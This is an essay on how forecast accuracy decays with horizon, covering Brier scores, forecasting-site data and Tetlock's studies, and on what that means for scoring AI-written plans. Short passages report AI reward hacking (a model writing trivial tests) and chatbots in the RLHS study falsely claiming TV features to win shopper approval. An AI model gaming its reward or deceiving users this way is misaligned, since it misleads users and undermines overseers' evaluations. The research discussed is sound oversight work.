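# How forecasting accuracy falls with time horizon, and what that means for judging AI plans

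## What judging a plan in advance asks of the evaluator

A forecast's horizon is the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome. Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon grows, so a weather forecast for tomorrow deserves more trust than one for a month from now. Fields differ a good deal in how quickly accuracy falls and how soon a forecaster does no better than a simple guess. Meteorologists, economists and political scientists have measured the decline, mainly to learn how much they can trust their own predictions.

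People who train and supervise AI systems now have a use for the same measurements. AI systems write plans for research projects, software and businesses, and somebody has to judge whether a plan is good, often long before its effects arrive. That judgement is a forecast even if the judge never states a probability. When the judgement is also used to train the system, the judge's mistakes about the future affect what the system learns to propose.

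### How feedback trains an AI system

Most training of this kind uses reinforcement learning. An AI system acts, perhaps by writing an answer or proposing a plan, and an evaluator scores the action. The evaluator can be a person, a group or another AI model. The numerical score is called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely in similar situations. The cycle repeats many thousands of times.

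Many tasks take several steps, so a reinforcement learning algorithm has to weigh a reward now against rewards later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a change to the usual objective, which is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ close to 1, the system learns to accept a low reward now if high rewards follow, while with γ at 0 it learns only from the reward for the current action.

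Open-ended tasks such as conversation have no fixed rule for scoring outputs, so developers ask people to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators pick the better of two outputs. A reward model learns to predict those picks and can then score far more outputs than people could. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used about 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, according to Leike (2022) in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*.

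The algorithm uses only the score, so a bad action that scores well becomes more common. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward through behaviour its designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues had a model write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so they were trivial to pass.

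An evaluator can reward an action after observing its results (outcome-based reward) or in advance, according to how useful they expect it to be (approval-based reward). In the board game Go, outcome-based reward is easy to give because a game ends within hours and the rules settle who won. Farquhar and colleagues built their method on approval-based reward. An overseer estimates how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and may not use what actually happened next to make that estimate. When results take years, which kind of reward works better depends largely on how good such advance estimates are.

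### Why checking might be easier than doing

AI systems will at some point do work that their evaluators could not have done themselves, but human oversight can still continue. For example, a reader who could never have found a mathematical proof may still be able to follow it. In a 2022 essay, Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), based much of his optimism on the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. If judging a piece of work takes less ability than producing it, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI system that has to produce the work. The person can then give useful scores on harder tasks, including the task of assisting other evaluators. Leike calls this scheme recursive reward modelling, and he expects it to work only for long enough to supervise AI systems that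 do alignment research.

He has repeated the principle in several places. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described it as the common theme of scalable oversight, which aims to train AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he claimed it only for "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

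Leike's essay gives examples from several fields in which judging something is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe there is a large class of formal problems whose answers are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a football match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. The example closest to judging a plan is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet when separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

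That figure is weaker support than it looks, because committees that reject most papers will agree fairly often by chance, and two judges who agree may both be wrong. Leike acknowledges that people dispute whether NeurIPS papers advance human knowledge, and says the evidence covers only the task of getting a paper accepted.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, rejects the principle almost entirely. He attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano a strong form of it, in which checking solutions is easy in general, so people can safely hand over work they do not understand. As a counterexample, Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, such as a refrigerator or a pair of flip-flops, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He did not know to look for them when he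 bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix them. He expects alignment work by AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

One commenter under the post replied that any product looks improvable to someone who studies it for long enough, and that a buyer with little time only needs a product that leaves them better off than buying nothing. People gain a great deal from relying on work they could not have done. The reply works well for refrigerators but less well where a hidden flaw could do serious harm. Wentworth, for his part, predicts what his research would find but does not present that research. Who is right depends on how much effort an evaluator can spend and how much harm the flaws they miss will do.

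Leike has since reported mixed results in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He wrote that people can still read and understand what AI systems produce, and that current methods depend on this. He also wrote that his team had worked for much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, roughly those without a clear right answer, but had made little progress and he did not know why. Judging a long-range plan is a very fuzzy task.

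### Where checking becomes forecasting

The principle is strongest when a check finishes quickly and doesn't depend on opinion. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) describes two such checks already in use. Mathematicians run AI-written proofs through Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and programmers run AI-written code against unit tests, which compare its behavior with what it should do. A proof that passes cannot later become false. A program that passes its tests may still fail on a case nobody thought of, so judging it involves some forecasting, but the evaluator can write another test and get the answer in seconds.

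Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists what makes a task easy to check: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result closely tracks the solution's quality. It also helps if the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei argues that the more of these properties a task has, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. As an example of a claim that is hard to check, he gives a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but researchers would need years to test for health benefits.

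Leike's essay contains a harder case of the same kind, taken from other alignment researchers. An AI system understands biology well enough to design a drug but cannot explain why the drug works. Doctors can run trials, but trials would not detect side effects that take very long to appear. Leike concedes that in this case people with AI assistance are no better at judging drugs than the system is at designing them. He also leaves open how much easier evaluating work is than producing it when evaluators get no feedback from the real world, as when they must review code without running it.

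Anyone who judges a long-range plan can check the arithmetic, spot a contradiction, or notice that a step is illegal. Judging whether the plan will work requires a forecast, and closer reading improves that forecast only as far as the future is predictable from what the reader can know today. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by the research organisation Ought, favours training on reasoning steps over training on results. It lists policy decisions and long-range forecasting among the tasks for which developers have no outcomes to train on.

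Developers already train AI systems on plans that nobody has carried out. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this for research plans. One AI model extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan from each of thousands of published papers. A second model wrote plans for the goals without access to the rubrics, and a frozen copy of that model graded the plans using the rubrics. The reward was mainly the share of requirements that a plan met. In early runs the plans grew much longer, because a long plan touches on more requirements and AI judges tend to favour length, so the researchers set a strict limit.

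Goel and colleagues say the ideal test would be to carry out each plan and observe the results, but that this is not feasible for most open-ended science. The marks need only point in the right direction. In 225 hours of work, machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals, and rated them more likely to lead to better outcomes. That is a real gain, but only in the experts' forecasts, because nobody ran the experiments. The marking schemes contain some hindsight because they come from finished studies, although the researchers told the model that extracted them to leave out specific results that no planner could have predicted.

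The question given to a model can reveal the criteria used to grade its plan. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that a research plan "admits no verifiable answer", and point out that when the goal and the criteria come from the same passage, a model can earn its reward by paraphrasing the question. They took the question from each paper's aims and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments, which reduced this leakage to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets.

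The system being judged can also mislead the person making the forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbots could see each product's features, but the shoppers could not. The researchers scored each shopper's decision from −1 to 1. Buying a product that lacked what the shopper needed scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. When the chatbots were rewarded for the shopper's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training but these scores fell. The chatbots learned to claim that televisions had a resolution they lacked.

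In one study, 200 human participants rated this chatbot 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation. Once they learned what they had bought, the rating dropped to 2.65, and their purchases had an average value of −0.16. A chatbot trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes was rated 3.69 before people learned what they had bought and 3.71 after, with an average purchase value of 0.43. The models were small and the purchases imaginary. Still, the horizon was only minutes long, and the shoppers' predictions went wrong because they relied on what the chatbot had told them, rather than because the outcome was far off. Evaluators can face the same problem, since an AI system that writes a plan usually also writes the case for it.

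### Two plans for a water utility

In an invented case, a town's water utility loses much of its treated water through old pipes, and households pay a flat fee however much they use. The managers ask an AI system what to do, and it proposes two plans. Under the leak-repair programme, crews survey the network and fix the worst pipes, and flow gauges show within six months whether losses have dropped. Under the metering and pricing reform, the utility fits a meter in every home and charges by volume. The reform costs money at first and annoys people, but the benefits come over eight years, as households change their habits and a steadier income lets the utility replace its pipes. The managers can afford only one plan, and the scores they give the two plans will also be used to train the system.

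By Wei's standards the repair programme is fairly easy to check, but the reform is not, because residents disagree about whether success means cheap water or less waste, the results take eight years to appear, and a run of dry summers could hide whatever the reform achieved. Managers who wanted to reward the AI system based on outcomes could score the repairs after half a year, but they would probably have replaced the system several times before they could score the reform. If they score both plans today, their score for the reform depends on an eight-year forecast.

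What evaluators have to forecast depends on what they want to know. They might ask about future conditions, such as how much water the town will use in eight years or whether the utility will be solvent. The answers depend on rainfall, whether the town grows and who wins the council elections, most of which has little to do with either plan.

To choose between the plans, the evaluators need only predict which will do better. A drought would come whichever plan they picked, so a mistake in predicting it partly cancels out of the comparison. Some of the error remains because charging by volume probably matters more when water is scarce. The town will carry out only one plan, so nobody will see what the other would have done. Even for the plan it carries out, the outcome may not show which parts of the work were done well. A commenter under Wentworth's post describes a product that fails if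 any one of a hundred workers makes a mistake. When it fails, a worker may never learn whether their own part was sound.

The managers may instead care most about whether a plan risks disaster, such as a tariff that leaves poor families without water. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith remarks that "the drinking water next year is not poisoned" is a much broader target than a company making a billion dollars by the end of next year. Many more futures satisfy it. So an evaluator who can't tell which plan will save more water might still see that one of them has a dangerous step. But some disasters are hard to catch in advance too. The drug in Leike's example does its harm too slowly for any test that doctors can run in time to detect it.

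Carlsmith also offers the most hopeful account of how evaluators could supervise plans beyond their own ability. Suppose someone cannot work out how to make a billion dollars legally within a year, but can recognise a good next step when an AI system suggests one. If the system optimises only for the reward on each suggestion, and cannot seize control of the reward, its best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion dollars. The utility's managers could supervise the reform this way, reviewing it each year using new meter readings. But their first decision, whether to start buying meters, would still rest on a forecast for the following eight years.

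Carlsmith's argument therefore needs evaluators who can tell a good step from a merely plausible one, and he accepts that some long-term tasks may not be "checkable" in this sense. He notes that if the system can persuade its evaluators to reward plans that will not work, they get plans that look good and fail, which is less dangerous than plans to seize power. The town would still spend money for years and get nothing.

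To judge how much to trust their scores, the managers first need to know how accuracy falls with the time horizon. The best evidence comes from the records of political and economic forecasts. The managers then have to estimate how far ahead their own questions can be forecast, predict what each plan would change, choose between the plans using noisy forecasts, and decide what to reward. Finally, they have to ask whether an AI system could forecast further ahead than they can.

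## Measuring how accuracy falls with the horizon

To learn from old forecasts, the utility's managers first need to measure how wrong each one was. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happened and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Luck plays a large part in any single result, so analysts average the score over many questions.

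Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, she expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her answer affects only (p − q)², which is zero when she states what she believes. Some other scores reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, from a public forecasting website, describes a rule that gives a forecaster a score equal to the probability she assigned to the correct answer. On whether a fair die will land on six, she would score 0.72 on average for stating the true chance of about 17%, and 0.80 for saying 5%.

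The other part of the sum, q(1 − q), is the score she expects even when her probabilities are exactly right. It is 0.09 for events with a 90% chance, 0.16 at 80% and 0.25 at 50%. Metaculus staff have pointed out that a perfectly calibrated forecaster still scores worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability lies between 30% and 70%. So a poor average may come from hard questions rather than poor forecasting.

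### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the difficulty of the questions from the quality of the answers. If an analyst groups forecasts by stated probability, their average Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

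Suppose the utility's engineer gives each of 100 pipes a probability of bursting this year. She gives 50% to each of 20 old pipes, of which 8 burst, and 10% to each of the other 80, of which 4 burst. Since 40% of the old pipes and 5% of the rest burst, her calibration error is 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.004. Those rates differ from the base rate of 12% by 28 and 7 percentage points, so her resolution is 0.2 × 0.28² + 0.8 × 0.07² = 0.0196. Uncertainty is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. Her Brier score is 0.004 − 0.0196 + 0.1056 = 0.090.

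She might then be asked which pipes will burst in a single year two decades away. She cannot know which ones the town will have replaced by then, so an honest answer might be 12% for every pipe. If the base rate holds, she is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because her forecasts no longer distinguish one pipe from another. Yet her score worsens only from 0.090 to 0.106. When events are rare, a forecaster can lose all skill with only a small change in the raw score.

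The split needs many forecasts to be useful. The owner of Calibration Ledger's *Track record*, a public log of one person's predictions, applies it once ten predictions have resolved, but ten outcomes are far too few to estimate a frequency in each of several groups.

### What counts as chance

People often compare forecasting records with chance, but they mean different things by "chance". With a base rate of 12%, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average. Always saying "no" scores 0.12, and always saying 12% scores about 0.106. The engineer's 0.090 is much better than 0.25 but only slightly better than 0.106.

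A skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative number is worse. The engineer's skill is 64% against always saying 50%, 25% against always saying "no" and 15% against the base rate. All three figures are correct, but 15% is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to pay for her forecasts, because anyone with the town's records could have quoted the 12% base rate.

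Metaculus's Baseline score compares forecasts with a flat version of chance, which gives 50% to a yes-or-no question, 1/N to each of N options, and equal weight to every value in the permitted range when the answer is a number. Metaculus calls this baseline "pretty easy to beat", which suits a score meant to encourage new users. Its Peer score accounts for difficulty by comparing each forecaster with everyone else on the same question, but the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. If everyone's accuracy falls with the horizon at the same rate, Peer scores will not show it.

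The choice of baseline can determine whether a group appears to have any skill. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied users of PredictionBook, another public forecasting site. People who had made only one prediction averaged 0.245, which beats always saying 50%. But among users with up to ten predictions, about 41% of the events happened, and saying 41% every time would have scored 0.242. This comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knew that figure in advance. A fairer baseline would use the frequency from earlier questions. The same ambiguity applies to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts' accuracy declined toward chance about five years out.

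When a forecast is of a quantity, such as how much water the town will use, the usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses. Analysts often divide it by the variance, the average squared distance of the quantity from its own mean. Suppose demand typically differs from its average by 5%, giving a variance of 25, and forecasts one year ahead typically miss by 3%, giving a mean squared error of 9. The ratio is 9/25 = 0.36. If forecasts five years ahead typically miss by 5%, the ratio is 1, and the managers would have done as well by quoting the average. One minus the ratio is a skill score with the historical average as its baseline. The longest horizon at which the ratio stays below 1 is the content horizon, which economists have estimated for growth and inflation.

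The historical average is a poor baseline for anything with a trend. If a town's population is growing, extending the line of past growth will beat the average for decades. To claim skill, a forecaster should have to beat that line or, for some series, a forecast that next year will look like this one.

### Why raw scores mislead across horizons

For some questions, the base rate changes as the window lengthens. Suppose a town has a 12% chance each year of a drought bad enough to force rationing, independent of other years. The chance of at least one such drought is 12% within one year, 47% within five and 92% within twenty. A forecaster who knows only these base rates and gives them as her forecasts would have expected Brier scores of 0.106, 0.249 and 0.072. She seems to get much worse and then better than at first, although she knows the same thing throughout. If the questions had asked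 about a drought in one named year, whether one or twenty years away, the base rate would have stayed at 12% and her expected score at 0.106.

Deadlines also cause a problem. Metaculus gives the example of a question asking whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. It can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline, so forecasters don't know the horizon of their forecast when they answer. An analyst who collects resolved questions before 2030 would find this one only if the answer were Yes. Early resolution therefore skews short horizons toward events that happened and long horizons toward events that didn't. On Metaculus, questions with longer lifetimes have tended to resolve Yes less often (the correlation is −0.13), and early resolution may account for part of that.

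Metaculus corrects for this in its scoring by giving zero points for the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so users cannot gain by starting near 100% and drifting down. Analysts who download the raw forecasts have to make their own correction, for example by keeping only questions whose original deadline has passed.

Long-range and short-range questions also tend to cover different topics. Long-range questions are often about population, climate or the movements of objects in space, where good models exist, while short-range questions lean towards markets, elections and weather. Dillon considered using PredictIt, a betting site with many long-lived questions, but decided against it. Most of the questions that ran for more than a year asked whether a named person would stand for president, and many had very low probabilities, so a forecaster could earn an excellent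 Brier score by answering "no" for each unlikely candidate.

Long-range questions with known answers are scarce. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, searched for systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts. He found only a few, all with serious limitations, and the follow-up study he commissioned was also hard to learn from. Old forecasters rarely stated probabilities, many wrote too vaguely to be checked, and most cases had no baseline for comparison. Even large collections can contain less evidence than their size suggests, because one shock can affect many forecasts at once. Dillon remarks that the pandemic probably affected many predictions made in 2015 about separate topics.

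### Two forecasting websites

PredictionBook and Metaculus hold some of the largest public collections of forecasts with known outcomes, and amateurs have used both to test whether accuracy falls with the horizon. PredictionBook opened in 2008 and lets anyone write or judge a question. Metaculus opened in 2015, and its moderators settle questions according to written rules. One detailed analysis, *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* by the pseudonymous researcher niplav, compares forecasts in three ways.

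In an invented example, two people forecast whether it will rain tomorrow and whether next week will be warm, and one of them answers ten hours after the other. An analyst can compare accuracy across horizons in three ways. She can pool all four forecasts and check whether those with longer horizons score worse. She can average the scores on each question and compare the one-day question with the one-week question. Or she can compare the earlier and later answers to a single question. In this example, longer horizons go with worse scores under all three methods.

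The real data were about 44,000 forecasts on 13,356 PredictionBook questions and 557 Metaculus questions. For Metaculus, niplav first had only the community prediction, a running median of users' forecasts, at up to 101 times per question. Metaculus later supplied 228,872 individual forecasts on 916 questions, and niplav repeated the analysis. In the table, a positive number means scores get worse as the horizon grows.

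| Comparison | PredictionBook | Metaculus, community prediction | Metaculus, individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled (correlation of horizon with Brier score) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Between whole questions (same correlation) | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Within one question (average rise in Brier score per day) | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |

Only the comparison within questions shows the same clear pattern on both sites, with forecasts on a question becoming more accurate as its resolution approaches. The pooled correlations are tiny and have opposite signs on the two sites. Between questions, neither Metaculus figure is distinguishable from zero, and PredictionBook's longer-running questions received slightly better forecasts.

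The comparison between questions is also crude. A question's length is measured from opening to resolution, but its average score covers every forecast made in that time, so the average for a three-year question includes forecasts from its final week. Most of the evidence is also short-range. Half the forecasts on each site had horizons under about four months, and fewer than a quarter reached a year.

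The estimated size of the effect within questions is unreliable. The fitted line rises by 0.0027 a day, so it passes the worst possible Brier score, 1, after about a year. This is impossible, as niplav acknowledges, and results from fitting straight lines to scores that have to level off. On PredictionBook, niplav also had to drop every question with fewer than ten forecasts because those questions produced absurd slopes, which left 849 questions.

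Estimates of how far ahead the users could forecast were less reliable. To make them, niplav fitted curves that rise towards a score of 0.25 and noted where they reached 0.24. On the individual Metaculus forecasts, an S-shaped curve reached 0.24 at 638 days and an exponential curve at 111 days. The two fitted the data almost equally well, so the estimate depended mostly on which curve niplav chose. Always forecasting 50% also scores 0.25, which makes it the weaker baseline for chance.

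When niplav fitted curves to each question separately, the median limit was 4.18 days with one type of curve and 4.64 days with the other, for both websites. These are exactly the limits the formulas give for round parameter values (−1 and 1 for the S-shaped curve, 0.5 for the exponential), which are probably the fitting software's starting guesses. The software seems to have left those guesses unchanged on many questions, so the medians don't measure human foresight.

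Forecasts can get worse with distance on every question even when long questions look no harder than short ones. Suppose a site has many questions about next week's weather, on which users score 0.24 a week ahead and 0.10 the day before. It also has many questions about town populations, on which they score 0.08 five years ahead and 0.03 one year ahead. Users improve on both as the date approaches. But when all the forecasts are pooled, those made a year or more ahead average 0.055 and those made within a week average 0.17, so accuracy seems to rise with the horizon. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and niplav and Dillon both think it probably explains the PredictionBook results.

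Dillon's figures, from 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts, fit that account. The last column below is the score users would have received if their stated probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
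| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Scores fell by 0.022 from the shortest horizon to the longest, which is an improvement, but expected scores fell by 0.020, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Users gave more extreme probabilities at long range, mostly low ones, probably because the questions were easier to predict. The mix of experienced and inexperienced users was similar at each horizon, so it does not explain the difference in scores. The Metaculus Journal has proposed an experimental measure based on the same principle, which puts a forecaster's score in context by treating her own probabilities as the true ones.

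Averages like these can hide errors that grow with the horizon. On both websites, events happened less often than users predicted, and the bias was stronger at long range. When Rethink Priorities fitted a correction to the PredictionBook forecasts, a stated 60% became about 55% for horizons under a year and about 41% beyond five years. Dillon does not recommend using the correction, since the long-range forecasts still looked poorly calibrated after he applied it. One possible cause of the bias is that people hesitate to give a plausible-sounding event a very low probability when it has a long time to happen. In a comment on the forum version of *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, niplav asked whether far-off events simply happen less often, which Dillon had not tested.

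Dillon's Metaculus data covered the community prediction on 798 questions. Its average score was 0.151 at horizons under a year and about 0.17 at longer ones, so accuracy fell with horizon, as expected, but only modestly. Many questions appeared in more than one of his horizon groups, so the comparison was partly between the same questions at different stages.

Metaculus's track-record page also lets visitors score forecasts made a chosen time before each question resolved. The figures below date from around 2023. The Metaculus Prediction is the site's own forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes.

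| Time before resolution | Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 |

The table is weak evidence that the Metaculus Prediction stays equally accurate from one month to three years and then gets much worse at five. The three-year row includes only the 57 questions, out of more than a thousand, that stayed open for at least three years and have since resolved, and these are probably unusual. A fair test would score the same 57 questions at one year and at one month. The five-year row averages only eight questions, so a single 90% forecast that fails adds 0.10 to the average, and one or two surprises could produce most of the apparent loss of accuracy.

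Even the headline score depends on when predictions are scored. By default, the page scores the prediction at the moment each question resolves, when users often know the answer. For questions resolved by March 2023, this gave the community prediction a score of 0.092, compared with about 0.126 when averaged over the whole life of each question.

### Reading a claim that accuracy decays

Readers can ask a few questions about a claim such as "forecasts are no better than chance after five years" before relying on it.

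- What would the simplest sensible rule have scored on the same questions? If the author compares only with 0.25, work out the base rate and try that.
- Did the forecasters face the same questions at each horizon? If not, easier topics at long range can hide decay, and harder ones can exaggerate it.
- Does "within five years" mean any time up to then, or one particular year? The base rate may have moved with the window.
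- How did the analyst treat questions that resolved early? Keeping them while their slower neighbours are still open skews the short horizons towards Yes.
- How many separate questions, and how many separate events, stand behind the longest horizon? Thousands of forecasts about one election are close to a single observation.
- If the author names a year at which foresight ends, does another reasonable curve through the same data give a similar year?

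## The record of political forecasts

The claim that foresight runs out after about five years comes from politics, where Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting and scoring experts' forecasts. He had the idea in 1984, during a bitter argument about the Soviet Union. Liberals feared that President Reagan would push its leaders to take a harder line, and conservatives thought the Soviet system could not change. Almost nobody expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, but both sides easily explained them afterwards. In the interview *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says this contrast made him want to track experts' predictions over time.

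### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His forecasters were 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, gives a total of about 29,000 predictions, while a review of *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives 82,361. Both figures are probably right, because most questions had three possible answers and each answer needed its own probability, so 82,361 probabilities amount to about 27,000 answered questions.

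One typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Another asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Jason Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, *Expert Political judgment*, describe how forecasters rated each answer from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Each expert covered four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it, with about 17 outcomes per country. Most forecasts looked one to five years ahead. Tetlock called one or two years "short-term" and three to five years "long-term".

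He compared the experts with several baselines. The weakest was random guessing, like a chimpanzee throwing darts at the possible answers, which gives each of three answers a one-in-three chance. Others were based on the base rate of each outcome or on a continuation of the recent past. The strongest were statistical models fitted to past data.

Specialists did hardly better in their own fields than other professionals. When Tetlock described the project to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in 1988, Kahneman guessed that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*, and Tetlock considers that a fair summary of his own results. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that rules that extrapolate from the recent past also beat the experts, and that the statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

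One reason is that forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and specialists did so more than outsiders, according to a summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they thought had little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not. Tetlock says that when experts were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% to 70% of the time.

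An expert who scores close to the chimpanzee may still know something, because overconfidence worsens the score. Suppose she says 85% on a series of yes-or-no questions and is right 67.5% of the time, well above chance. Her expected Brier score is 0.675 × 0.325 + (0.85 − 0.675)² = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

People often cite Tetlock's study as if it showed that experts are useless. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) repeats the popular version, in which top pundits do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, and calls it generally true except for a small group who did a little better than chance. Tetlock called this group "foxes" because they drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, unlike the "hedgehogs" who applied one big idea to everything. He rejects the conclusion that experts are useless, and says instead that they know less than they think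 on some questions and have trouble beating simple rules on others.

### The claim about five years

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner wrote that in this research "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out". Readers have tended to remember this as accuracy reaching chance at five years. Tetlock and Gardner also wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

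In a footnote to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser compares the claim with the scores in the 2005 book. In the table below, "outsiders" are professionals forecasting outside their own field. Lower calibration error and higher resolution are better.

| Forecasters and horizon | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, short-term | 0.023 | 0.027 |
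| Specialists, long-term | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Outsiders, short-term | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Outsiders, long-term | 0.020 | 0.021 |

Tetlock's method for converting these scores into plainer terms puts the average gap between the specialists' probabilities and the actual frequencies at about 15 percentage points at short range and 16 at long range. The specialists' probabilities accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range. Outsiders lost less resolution than specialists, and the outsiders' calibration improved. Muehlhauser says the differences were smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

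The specialists also had little accuracy to lose as the horizon lengthened. Always forecasting the exact base rate would score zero on both calibration error and resolution. If the two measures combine as in Murphy's formula, calibration error minus resolution shows how each group compares with the base rate. The specialists did better than it by 0.004 at short range and worse by 0.005 at long range, while outsiders stayed within 0.001 of it. So if "chance" means the base rate, the experts were already close to chance after a year or two and still close to it after five.

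The book could not settle what happens at longer horizons, because only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due by 2005. Tetlock acknowledges this in a later paper with Karvetski and colleagues, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). He and his co-authors write that accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that depended on the region, the moment in history and the outcome. But they say the project did not show that forecasting is futile beyond three or five years, because the project "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". They also deny that it showed experts to be no better than the chimpanzee.

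### Forecasts that took 25 years to come due

The 2024 paper supplies some of the missing data. As a sideline to the main project, Tetlock had asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these came due in 2022. The forecasts covered nuclear proliferation and national borders, both of which change slowly. Both groups forecast which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test to prove it. Only the 1997 group forecast which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

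Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were difficult but possible to forecast. They wanted to avoid questions like who would be the American president in 25 years, which nobody could predict, or whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon, which was obviously unlikely. They chose to ask about countries that had a past or current nuclear weapons programme or the means to start one, and about borders where a news reader could imagine trouble.

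Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In 1988, the four who said that much of their career had involved nuclear weapons or their spread counted as nuclear experts. In 1997, people counted as experts on a subject if they had written about it, which gave eleven nuclear experts and nine border experts. The other forecasters were highly educated generalists.

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Both groups had made forecasts about Pakistan and North Korea, and the 1988 group had also made one about India, so the events in 5 of the 42 nuclear questions happened within 25 years, a base rate of 12%. The events in 9 of the 40 border questions also happened, or 23%, including Sudan's split and Russia's seizures of land in Georgia and Ukraine.

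Across all horizons, the nuclear experts had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. Calibration error was almost the same for both groups, at 0.002 and 0.003. They differed mainly in resolution, which was 0.046 for the experts and 0.023 for the generalists. For the 25-year window, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%.

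When nuclear experts put a probability above 50% on a country going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. The researchers had suspected that the experts would raise more false alarms, since nuclear specialists matter more if nuclear weapons are spreading.

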